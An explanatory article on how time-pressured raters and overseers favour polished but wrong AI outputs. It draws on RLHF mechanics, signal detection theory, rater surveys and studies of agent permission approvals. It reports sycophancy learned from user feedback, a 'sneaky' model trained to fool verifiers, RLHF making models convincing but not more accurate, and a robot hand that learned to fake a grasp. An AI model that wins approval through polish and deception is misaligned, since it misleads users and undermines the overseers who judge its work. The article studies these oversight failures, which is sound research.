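# How time pressure on human overseers biases feedback towards AI outputs that look good but are worse

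## What does it mean for feedback to favour legible but worse outputs?

Companies that build large language models use human judgement to shape how the models answer. People called raters compare or grade outputs, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Raters are one kind of overseer, a term that also covers anyone who approves an AI system's outputs or actions in use. Overseers often have seconds or minutes for a judgement that would take much longer to make properly, so they are bound to make some random mistakes. A stronger claim is that a short time budget (the time allowed or paid for one judgement) biases verdicts towards outputs that read well at a glance, and that training then amplifies this bias.

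Suppose a user asks how much interest they will pay on a loan of £10,000 at 6% a year, with interest charged monthly on the remaining balance and twelve equal monthly repayments. A polished answer has a heading, a neat table and a friendly tip about repaying early, but it calculates the interest as 6% of the full £10,000, or £600, and gives a monthly payment of £883.33. A plain answer, in two unformatted sentences, gives the interest as about £328, because the borrower owes less each month, and the monthly payment as £860.66.

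The plain answer is right. The polished one calculates interest on the full £10,000 for the whole year, although by the last month the borrower owes less than £900. A rater with one minute to choose can confirm the polished answer's sum, that 6% of £10,000 is £600, but would need the loan formula or a spreadsheet to confirm the plain answer's £328. Someone who works with loans would spot the problem in seconds, because the average debt over the year is only a little more than half the original sum, but many other raters would probably pick the polished answer.

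### From a click to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such clicks to change a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy (the language model being trained).

The feedback mostly takes one of two forms. An approval label is a verdict on a single output, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. A preference label records which of two outputs a rater judged better. Raters often mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers commonly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In the loan case, the label would record that the rater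 chose the polished answer, but not that they had doubts or only had a minute.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. A mistaken label therefore shifts the scores most when the reward model had ranked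 the pair correctly.

Policy training comes last. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model scores the responses at this stage, so nobody needs to read them.

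OpenAI wrote that account after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and it notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The users were under no time limit, so the case isn't evidence about time pressure, but it makes it plausible that a model can learn a preference for pleasing answers from approval labels.

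RLHF is now only one part of how developers refine a model. When a program can check the answer, as it could with the loan, developers can reward correctness directly. AI systems also give much of the feedback that people used to give. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Hurried judgement matters most for requests that no program can grade, such as advice or the analysis of a long document.

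### True quality, the hurried judgement and the learned reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to run together:

- True quality is what the developer actually wants, for example a correct answer. Their symbol is R*, and they usually ground it in the judgement of experts without a time limit. In their question-answering task, three to five people with unlimited time settled each right answer. In their programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test, 34 on average.
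- The hurried human judgement is the verdict of one person inside a time budget. It carries that person's shortcuts and oversights.
- The learned reward is the reward model's imitation of the human judgement. It is cheap enough to compute millions of times, and it is the quantity that training raises.

A rater may misjudge an output's quality by missing a mistake, or the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from a limited sample of the raters' choices, even if those choices were all correct. Time limits affect the rater's judgement, but either kind of error can produce a model whose outputs are polished and wrong. Such outputs alone are therefore not evidence that raters were rushed.

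Casper and colleagues stress that the reward model learns what people approve of, so training can favour outputs that win approval over outputs that are good. They describe an experiment in which people judged from flat images whether a robotic hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as grasping it. They argue that limits on time and attention can have the same effect even when all the information is on the screen, because raters can't assess what they have no time to read. Wen and colleagues found a comparable result with text, where RLHF made models more convincing to time-limited evaluators but no more accurate.

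"Worse" here means lower in true quality. Polish is not itself a fault. A clear layout helps the reader, and Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. Even a careful judge would often choose the tidier of two correct answers. Polish becomes a problem when a judge bases a choice on it but, with enough time, would have based that choice on correctness.

### Looking good and being easy to check

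"Legible" has two senses in this literature. It can mean apparent quality, which is how good an output looks on a quick reading, based on cues such as fluency, confidence, length and layout. It can also mean checkability, which is how reliably a judge can tell, within a given effort, whether the output is correct.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "legible" in the stricter sense, for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They formally define checkability by two conditions. Completeness requires that a helpful model produces correct solutions and that the verifier, a person or a smaller model, accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a model of the same class trained to fool it. No real verifier is perfect, so in practice they look for high acceptance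 of good solutions and low acceptance of deliberately misleading ones.

An output can look good and still be wrong. The same researchers trained a "sneaky" model, rewarding it when its solutions to school mathematics problems were wrong but still convinced the verifier. As training went on, the solutions became more convincing and harder to check, and people working under time limits judged them less accurately.

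An answer can also be easy to check without looking good. The plain loan answer would be much easier to check with twelve lines of monthly balances underneath it. These would look dull, but any rater could add up the interest column. An error would show in such a table, whereas the table in the polished answer only repeats a wrong payment twelve times. Making answers easier to check may also reduce their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues found such a loss, the "legibility tax", when they trained for checkability.

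In the phrase "legible but worse", then, "legible" means high in apparent quality. Greater checkability would protect a hurried rater.

### Time pressure, workload and fatigue

A judge is under time pressure when they have less time than they need to apply their normal method. This depends as much on the judge as on the time allowed. One minute is ample for the loan specialist but far too short for someone who has to look up the formula. Time pressure can also arise without a timer. Casper and colleagues point out that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners whatever the official limit is.

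Workload is the number and difficulty of cases in a given period. Fatigue is a decline in performance from continued work, and it can set in without a time limit, for example in the seventh hour of an untimed shift. A rater who starts the morning with a sixty-second timer is under time pressure but not tired. Someone with 400 cases to clear before six o'clock may be both. If errors rise on busy days, the rise alone doesn't show whether time pressure or fatigue is responsible. The distinction matters in practice because a rest break doesn't give raters more time for each case.

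A judge may also lack the ability to find some errors, and more time does not help with those. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

### Two ways to approve more wrong outputs

If a hurried rater approves twice as many wrong outputs as before, they may have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or more willing to approve outputs in general. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two changes separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this separation the theory's major contribution to psychology.

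Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is right, such as a feeling of how correct it seems. Right answers tend to produce more evidence than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge approves an answer whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from right answers and the average from wrong ones, in standard deviations. The criterion's position, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the judge leans towards approval.

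Both come from two observable rates. Let H be the share of right outputs that the rater approves and F the share of wrong outputs that they approve, which is the rate of false approvals. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Imagine a batch of 200 outputs, half of them wrong. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

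| Rater | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | d′ | c | Wrong outputs among all approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 18% |
| Hurried, less able to tell | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 33% |
| Hurried, more lenient | 97 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2.13 | −0.81 | 29% |

Both hurried raters approve 40 wrong outputs. The less able rater has lost about half their sensitivity, but their leaning towards approval or rejection has hardly changed. The lenient rater can tell right from wrong as well as before, but approves on less evidence. If a study reported only the number of false approvals, the two raters would look the same.

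The remedy depends on the rater. If the lenient rater goes back to the old threshold, they will again approve about 90 of the 100 right outputs and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Instructions or incentives might achieve this, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that changing the payoffs in experiments with people shifts their threshold without affecting their ability to discriminate. The less able rater would have to reject 40 of the 100 right outputs to get false approvals down to 20 of 100, so they need more time, or evidence that is quicker to take in.

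The distinction between sensitivity and criterion has changed practice in factory inspection. Stanislaw and Todorov describe inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. The remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity were falling instead. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* computes both d′ and the criterion and analyses them across successive blocks of work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to people whose job is to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

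d′ and c separate cleanly only if the evidence follows a normal curve for both right and wrong outputs, with equal spread. Researchers can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts. The labels for errors are also reversed in some fields. A factory inspector or a radiologist says "yes" to a fault or a disease, so what they call a miss corresponds to a false approval by a rater.

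### When there is no "approve" option

Much of the feedback in RLHF is pairwise. The rater has to choose one of two answers even if both are wrong, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer. Because the rater has no option to approve an answer, a general readiness to say yes can't affect the label. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) defines the criterion in a two-option task as a tendency to pick one position over the other. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, a habit of clicking on the left adds noise but doesn't favour any type of answer.

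The reward model's formula also implies that equal leniency towards all outputs has no effect, because only the difference r_A − r_B matters and adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Stanislaw and Todorov also give a conversion from d′ to expected accuracy in a pairwise task with one right and one wrong option. For the raters in the table, the expected accuracy is 93% for the unhurried rater, 78% for the less able one and 93% for the lenient one.

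Leniency therefore does not affect pairwise labels, and lost sensitivity adds errors that need not favour either side. Haste can bias the labels towards polish only through the features that the rater notices. In a toy model of this, a rater gives an answer *a* points if it is correct plus *b* points if it is polished, and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Every pair has one right and one wrong answer, and exactly one of the two is polished. The weights *a* and *b* are again invented.

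| Rater | a (correct) | b (polished) | Picks the right answer when it is the polished one | Picks the right answer when the wrong one is polished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| Hurried, noisier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Hurried, tilted | 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |

The noisier rater makes many more mistakes than the unhurried one but weighs correctness against polish in the same ratio, so a reward model trained on enough of their labels would still rank a plain right answer above a polished wrong one. The tilted rater has become much less sensitive to correctness but notices polish as well as before, as one might expect if layout takes a second to notice and a loan calculation takes several minutes to check. A reward model fitted to the tilted rater's labels ranks the polished wrong answer first. More labels from similar raters would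 only reinforce that ranking, and the policy would receive twice as much reward for polish as for correctness.

Raters respond to surface features. Lambert lists known biases in preference data towards longer answers, certain formatting habits and answers that agree with the user, along with a "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the choice. Raters who stop reading early might be expected to show prefix bias, but it can also occur when time isn't short. To show that haste is responsible, an experiment has to vary the time limit and separately examine pairs in which the more polished answer is the less correct one. Average accuracy would barely distinguish the two raters in the table. It is 62% for the rater who is merely noisy and 60% for the one whose labels would teach a model to prefer the wrong answer.

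## How much time do people who rate or review AI outputs get?

AI developers publish little about how long their raters get for each judgement. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, raters themselves and a survey that a trade union helped to run. Some raters clearly get a few minutes per judgement and find that too short, but nobody has measured how common this is across the industry.

### Minutes per task

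Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that thousands of people at outside firms such as Appen and Accenture checked answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, some for as little as $14 an hour. According to documents that workers shared with Bloomberg, the deadline for auditing an answer could be as short as three minutes, though typical deadlines may have been longer. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws, in which the raters had no particular expertise.

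Whether three minutes is too short depends on what the rater has to do. In its guidelines, Google told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One example answer dated a Michael Jackson film to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google treated as a minor error. A rater who followed these instructions would miss many errors however long the deadline was. Google replied that some of the workers may have been rating tone and presentation, not accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. If they were, a short deadline is easier to defend, because judging tone takes less time than checking a dosage.

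*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, has the fullest figures. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on, at least once in a while, because the estimated time was too short. Skipping protects a rater's accuracy, but it may leave the longest tasks to people who are more willing to guess.

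The Alphabet Workers Union, which co-produced the survey, represents contractors as well as direct employees of Google's parent company, so it has an interest in showing that conditions are poor. The survey went out through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, in jobs that included content moderation and writing as well as rating AI outputs. They gave their opinions on whether they had enough time, but nobody compared their error rates with the time they took.

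The interviews do describe task times similar to those in the Bloomberg documents. A contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day under close monitoring, with five minutes per task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that recruits people to train AI, recalled projects where workers were expected to finish a task in five minutes, and a single task meant reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, reading 1,250 words once would take the full five minutes, leaving no time to grade the text or write feedback.

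Short time limits are worse when raters lack expertise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised content they weren't qualified to judge until late 2024, when it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

More recent accounts give fewer numbers. In *digital boss*, a blog post about a spell of AI-training work, Salomons (2026) describes timed tasks and software that gave the work to someone else when the time ran out. This is one person's experience, but the rule is similar to those in the survey interviews. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Some of them review the others' work, and they treat very fast completion as one sign that a contractor has secretly used AI. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several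 companies, told Cox about choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which produces bad labels for reasons unrelated to a shortage of time.

### How pay rules create pressure

The pressure a time budget puts on a rater depends on what happens when they run over. Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour, the median in the survey, and the vendor expects each task to take five minutes, which makes a task worth $1.25. The table shows the rater's effective hourly pay under three pay rules for different amounts of care.

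| Pay rule | 2.5 minutes spent | 5 minutes spent | 10 minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 per task, however long it takes | $30 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Hourly pay, for at most five minutes per task | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Hourly pay, but the task expires unpaid after five minutes | $15 | $15 | $0 |

Casper and colleagues pointed out that paying raters a fixed sum per task rewards speed even without a deadline. But a rater gains from finishing early only if another task is available, and 66% of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks.

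In the survey interviews, a worker at Telus, another vendor, described a cap on paid time. The worker checked whether YouTube videos broke the platform's rules and was paid for at most five minutes per video, even if the video lasted three hours and the worker spent ten minutes on it. Such a cap gives workers no reason to finish in less than five minutes, but any checking beyond that is unpaid.

An automatic time-out is harsher, because a rater who runs over loses pay for the time already spent. A rater who is still unsure near the limit earns more by submitting a guess than by running over. The former Outlier worker described tasks that expired unpaid after an hour. Other tasks gave workers two hours to make an AI system fail, and paid nothing if it didn't. Both the cap and the time-out have the greatest effect on difficult cases, where extra checking would probably help most.

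Employers can also create pressure without changing the pay for a task. One contractor told the survey's interviewers that the head of Google's rating projects had warned people at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had written to the US Congress about the pace of work on Bard, told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Uncertainty may add to the pressure. In the survey, 86% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job somewhat or very unclear, and raters who don't know what speed is required have a reason to work faster than necessary.

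### Where human judgement enters in 2026

Developers still pay people to judge ordinary conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. One of their guides defines an excellent response as helpful, accurate, clear, natural and suitably warm, so the same rating covers both warmth and accuracy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

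Other work goes to specialists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor and Surge that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, sometimes at $150 an hour or more, to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. At $150 an hour, each extra minute of checking costs $2.50, compared with 25 cents for a rater paid $15 an hour, so the developer has a stronger reason to limit how long specialists spend checking.

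Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria by which an output gains or loses points. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *JudgmentBench* that rubrics are expensive to create, but that developers commonly assume they are easy to automate afterwards. Researchers have begun to use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. It makes sense to give an expert hours to write a rubric that an AI grader will then apply thousands of times. But if a hurried expert leaves out a criterion, it will be missing from all of those scores.

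AI graders also need checking, usually against human judgments. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a "reasoning" model and one from a more conventional model. An AI judge that had agreed fairly well with human ratings on an earlier set of stories scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, but the students gave the reasoning model's stories only 55% of their overall votes. The judge's scores were associated with surface features such as sentence length, so without the students' votes a developer might have mistaken the judge's preference for a certain style for a measure of depth.

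The students were also a weak standard, since any two of them agreed only 54% of the time, barely more than chance. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. A pair contained 800 to 1,200 words, so reading one in 108 seconds would take a speed of at least 440 words a minute, even with no time spent answering the six questions. The fastest student was probably skimming. This doesn't seem to explain the overall preference, because leaving out any one student changed it by only two to four percentage points.

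Experiments that impose time limits set them in the same range or lower. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for a school mathematics solution, and Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes or more, depending on the task. Three minutes matches the shortest deadline in the Bloomberg documents, so that limit is plausible for commercial rating, but not for lawyers assessing long documents or a team writing a rubric.

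### Approving what agents do

People also review AI outputs after training, when they supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. An agent may ask for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of these requests. The users have no time limit, but they may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, often in the middle of other work. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the requests.

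Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. For example, two users might each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One reads every request and rejects the ten dangerous ones, along with 20 harmless ones that aren't needed. The other rejects 30 at random. Both would have a 97% approval rate, although the second user would probably stop none of the dangerous requests.

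Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This is consistent with users reading plans more carefully than single commands, but they can also reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. That reason applies less often to a simple command, such as one that lists files.

Anthropic tested whether reviewers are careless in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so that they knew which request should be rejected. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

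This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the approval rate, although Anthropic published it to promote the automated check as a replacement for manual approval. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because they were working in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

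The testers' false approval rate was 86.4%, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they approved the harmless requests in the experiment. If they approved those at the same 97% rate as ordinary users, they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (d′ of about 0.8) and strongly inclined to approve (c of about −1.5). This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people.

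The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic did not vary the time available, so this decline is not evidence about time limits. It could be due to fatigue or to a habit of approving requests, formed over a long run of harmless ones.

Automating these approvals moves some of the human work to a later stage. Some companies that use the automated check let the agent run, in one case overnight, and have engineers review the finished code. Anthropic reports that business users of the check submit about 25% more batches of code changes. Unless a company also spends more hours on review, each batch will get less human attention.

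## What does a shortage of time do to a person's judgement?

Most research on hurried judgement does not involve AI. Psychologists have timed people as they chose between gambles, watched moving dots or formed an impression of a stranger. Hurried people answer on less evidence, which by itself mostly adds random mistakes. Haste favours polished outputs only if the evidence people skip also differs from the evidence they use.

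### Stopping early

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the same pattern in insects, rodents and primates. Psychologists often explain this pattern with the drift diffusion model. Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two answers. Each moment of thought yields a little evidence for one or the other, some of it misleading. The judge keeps a running total, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for the better answer and falls with evidence for the worse one. If the total reaches *a*, they choose the better answer, and if it reaches −*a*, they choose the worse one.

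On average the total rises by *v* per unit of time, and *s* measures the random variation around that average. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two results for this model:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

A judge in a hurry can't do much about *v*, which depends on their skill and the difficulty of the case, but they can lower *a* and decide on less evidence. With *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, lowering *a* from 2 to 1 cuts the average decision time from 3.05 units to 0.92, and accuracy from 88% to 73%. If there are no gaps between cases, a judge with the lower *a* makes 2.7 times as many correct choices per hour, but also 7.4 times as many wrong ones. Pay per task therefore rewards a lower *a*, unless someone checks the work.

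Bogacz and colleagues also model a judge who must answer at a fixed time T and picks whichever answer is ahead. The judge's accuracy is Φ(v√T/s), where Φ gives the share of the normal curve below a given point. If T is set to each judge's average time above, accuracy falls from 88% to 81% for the patient judge and from 73% to 68% for the hasty one. Judges who control their own time do better because they can stop as soon as the evidence is clear and spend longer when it is mixed. In this model, a quota for the whole day therefore reduces accuracy less than an equally tight deadline on every case.

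So far the mistakes have no direction. The judge starts midway between the two thresholds, which means they have no prior bias, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* explains, and haste harms polished and plain answers equally. This changes if something gives one answer a head start, *h*, for example if a neat layout makes it seem better before the judge has read a word. When the worse answer has the head start, the chance of choosing it is

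[exp(2v(a + h)/s²) − 1] / [exp(4va/s²) − 1]

When the better answer has the head start, *h* is negative. The table uses the same *v* and *s* as before and an invented head start of 0.5.

| | Patient judge (a = 2) picks the worse answer | Hasty judge (a = 1) picks the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 12% | 27% |
| Better answer has the head start | 6% | 10% |
| Worse answer has the head start | 21% | 54% |

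The head start of half a unit is a quarter of the way to the patient judge's threshold and halfway to the hasty judge's, so the patient judge usually overcomes it, but the hasty judge follows it more than half the time. Stopping early can therefore turn a weak bias into a strong one, but only if the weak bias already exists.

The model is well supported for simple tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*, it accurately predicted how long people took to judge moving dots, whether the instructions stressed speed or accuracy. But researchers typically apply it to very fast choices, and a rater may spend minutes on one answer. The model also treats evidence as a steady stream, whereas a reader chooses which parts of an answer to look at.

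### Fewer cues and simpler rules

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) recorded which information people look at when time is short. Sixteen students chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. A computer hid every payoff and probability behind a box that opened only while the mouse pointer was on it. Each student made 40 choices, half of them with a 15-second limit on each. In pilot tests without a limit, people had taken about 50 seconds per choice.

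With the time limit, students opened boxes about 17 times per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome, 40% instead of 37%. They also shifted slightly from working through one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on a single outcome, though this shift was of borderline statistical significance.

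Payne and colleagues scored the choices on a scale where 0 is as good as picking at random and 1 means always taking the gamble with the highest expected value. In the first half of the session, the time limit cut the average score from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, the average was 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it, apparently because the students had learned to choose well with half the information.

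Ten other students did the same task with 25 seconds per choice. They read faster, and perhaps concentrated a little more on the likely outcomes, but they didn't change strategy. Payne and colleagues compared two small experiments and hypothesised that people first speed up, then read selectively, and change strategy only when the pressure is severe.

Their computer simulations help explain how people can skip so much and still choose well. They ran ten decision rules on random problems with two to eight options, and limited how many basic steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, each rule could take. The table shows four of the rules on problems where some attributes matter much more than others. Scores again run from 0 for random choice to 1 for the best possible choice.

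| Rule | No limit | 100 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every attribute of every option | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Add up the attributes as if all mattered equally | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Pick the option that is best on the most important attribute | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Take the first option that passes a minimum on every attribute | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

A judge who is limited to 50 steps and tries to weigh everything runs out of time before reaching some of the options. A judge who compares all the options on the most important attribute scores twice as high under the same limit. Even without a limit, that simple rule gets 90% of the benefit of weighing everything for about 40% of the work. The best rule varied with the type of problem, but several simple ones still worked well under time pressure, so a time limit need not ruin a judgement.

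In both the simulation and the experiment, every attribute was equally quick to read. In the loan example, though, correctness is the most important attribute and also the slowest to check. A rater who started with it would run out of time and have to choose on layout or tone. The students' recovery may not carry over to raters either, because the students practised on 40 problems of the same form, while a rater may go from a question about medication to one about state law.

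People simplify their judgements when slowness is costly, even without a deadline. *Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) reports three studies in which people drew conclusions from a computerised board of information, with pressure created either by limiting the time for each choice or by making slowness costly. When either kind of pressure was high, the best predictor of people's choices was a rule that takes the cues one at a time and stops at the first that separates the options. When pressure was low, the best predictor was a weighted sum of all the cues. Paying raters per task also makes slowness costly, so it may well change how they judge in the same way as a timer.

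Asking people to be careful may not undo this. In the experiments in *When time is money*, people generally adapted well when delay was costly, but they earned less when their goal was accuracy than when it was saving effort. One plausible reason is that those aiming for accuracy kept to a thorough method they had no time to finish, like the rule in the simulation that weighs everything.

Selective reading doesn't always favour the more attractive option. Peter Wright's 1974 study of the "harassed decision maker", which Payne and colleagues count among the best-known work on time pressure, found that hurried people gave more weight to unfavourable evidence. A rater who reacted this way would be less lenient and reject more outputs. But a hurried rater may notice a clumsy sentence or a cramped layout and miss the wrong loan formula, which takes work to find. The extra weight on faults could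 then lower the plain answer's rating without lowering the polished one's. This is only a guess, because Wright did not compare texts of this kind.

### Settling on a first impression

Time pressure also makes people hold on to what they thought first. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested this in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. Kruglanski's *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004) summarises two of them. In one, participants formed an impression of a person. Early information influenced them more if they were short of time, and less if they expected to have to account for their judgement.

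The other experiment concerned estimates of the chance that several things will all happen. People tend to start from the chance of one of them and adjust too little, so their estimate is too high. Time pressure made this error larger, and accountability made it smaller. Kruglanski gives the direction of these effects but not their size. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* confirmed the result on first impressions in further experiments, one of which again varied the time available.

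The impression people settle on depends on what comes to mind most easily. Kruglanski describes a study in which Chiu and colleagues told Chinese and American participants that either a single bull or a whole herd of cattle had escaped and struck a farmer. The two groups gave similar explanations when they had plenty of time. Under time pressure, the Americans put more weight on the bull's character when a single bull had escaped, and the Chinese participants put more weight on the herd's character when the whole herd had. Chiu's team had expected this because earlier work suggested that Americans more readily explain events by an individual's character and Chinese people by a group's.

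Time pressure therefore seems to strengthen whichever idea comes to mind most easily, rather than push judgement in one fixed direction. For a rater looking at AI output, that idea probably comes from the layout, the tone and the opening lines.

Kruglanski also reports that people are more confident under time pressure, apparently because they think of fewer alternatives. If this holds for raters, a hurried rater may mark a strong preference for the wrong answer. Developers then couldn't rely on preference strength to identify doubtful labels.

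People tend to treat fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. A clear, well-spaced answer can therefore seem somewhat more credible before anyone has checked it. Unhurried readers are affected too, but they have more time to correct their first impression.

Experiments on how people judge essay writers show a similar two-step pattern. Readers assume that a writer believes what the essay argues, even when they know that someone else assigned the position. Kruglanski describes evidence that readers start from this assumption and then adjust for the assignment, but that adjusting takes effort and they do less of it when they have less mental capacity to spare. A rater who starts from "this looks right" and has no time to check would make a comparable mistake. But none of these experiments tested whether a time limit increases the effect of fluency.

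Hurried raters may also satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, uses the word more widely, for quick methods of inference that avoid heavy computation. Simon's version is the last rule in the table of simulations, where it did badly with or without a time limit. A rater who satisfices would approve an output once it had passed a few checks. If those checks are whether the output answers the question, reads well and contains no obvious mistake, the polished loan answer passes them all. When pairs are shown in random order, taking the first acceptable answer would mostly add noise.

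### How haste can reverse a preference

A simple model shows what happens when a rater takes in polish faster than correctness. Response A is better on the surface by 2 points, and response B is better in substance by 3. The rater sees the surface at once. After *t* minutes, substance counts with a weight of 1 − exp(−t/5), which starts at 0 and climbs towards 1. B's lead is then

L(t) = 3 × [1 − exp(−t/5)] − 2

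and the chance that a rater chooses B is σ(L), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

After one minute, substance has a weight of 0.18, B trails A by 1.46 points, and 81% of raters choose A. After ten minutes, the weight is 0.86, B leads by 0.59 points, and 64% choose B. Raters are evenly split at about 5.5 minutes.

For comparison, the right-hand column below assumes that raters take in the surface as slowly as the substance, so both have the weight 1 − exp(−t/5).

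| Time spent | Share choosing A if the surface counts at once | Share choosing A if both count at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 81% | 45% |
| 3 minutes | 66% | 39% |
| 5.5 minutes | 50% | 34% |
| 10 minutes | 36% | 30% |
| No limit | 27% | 27% |

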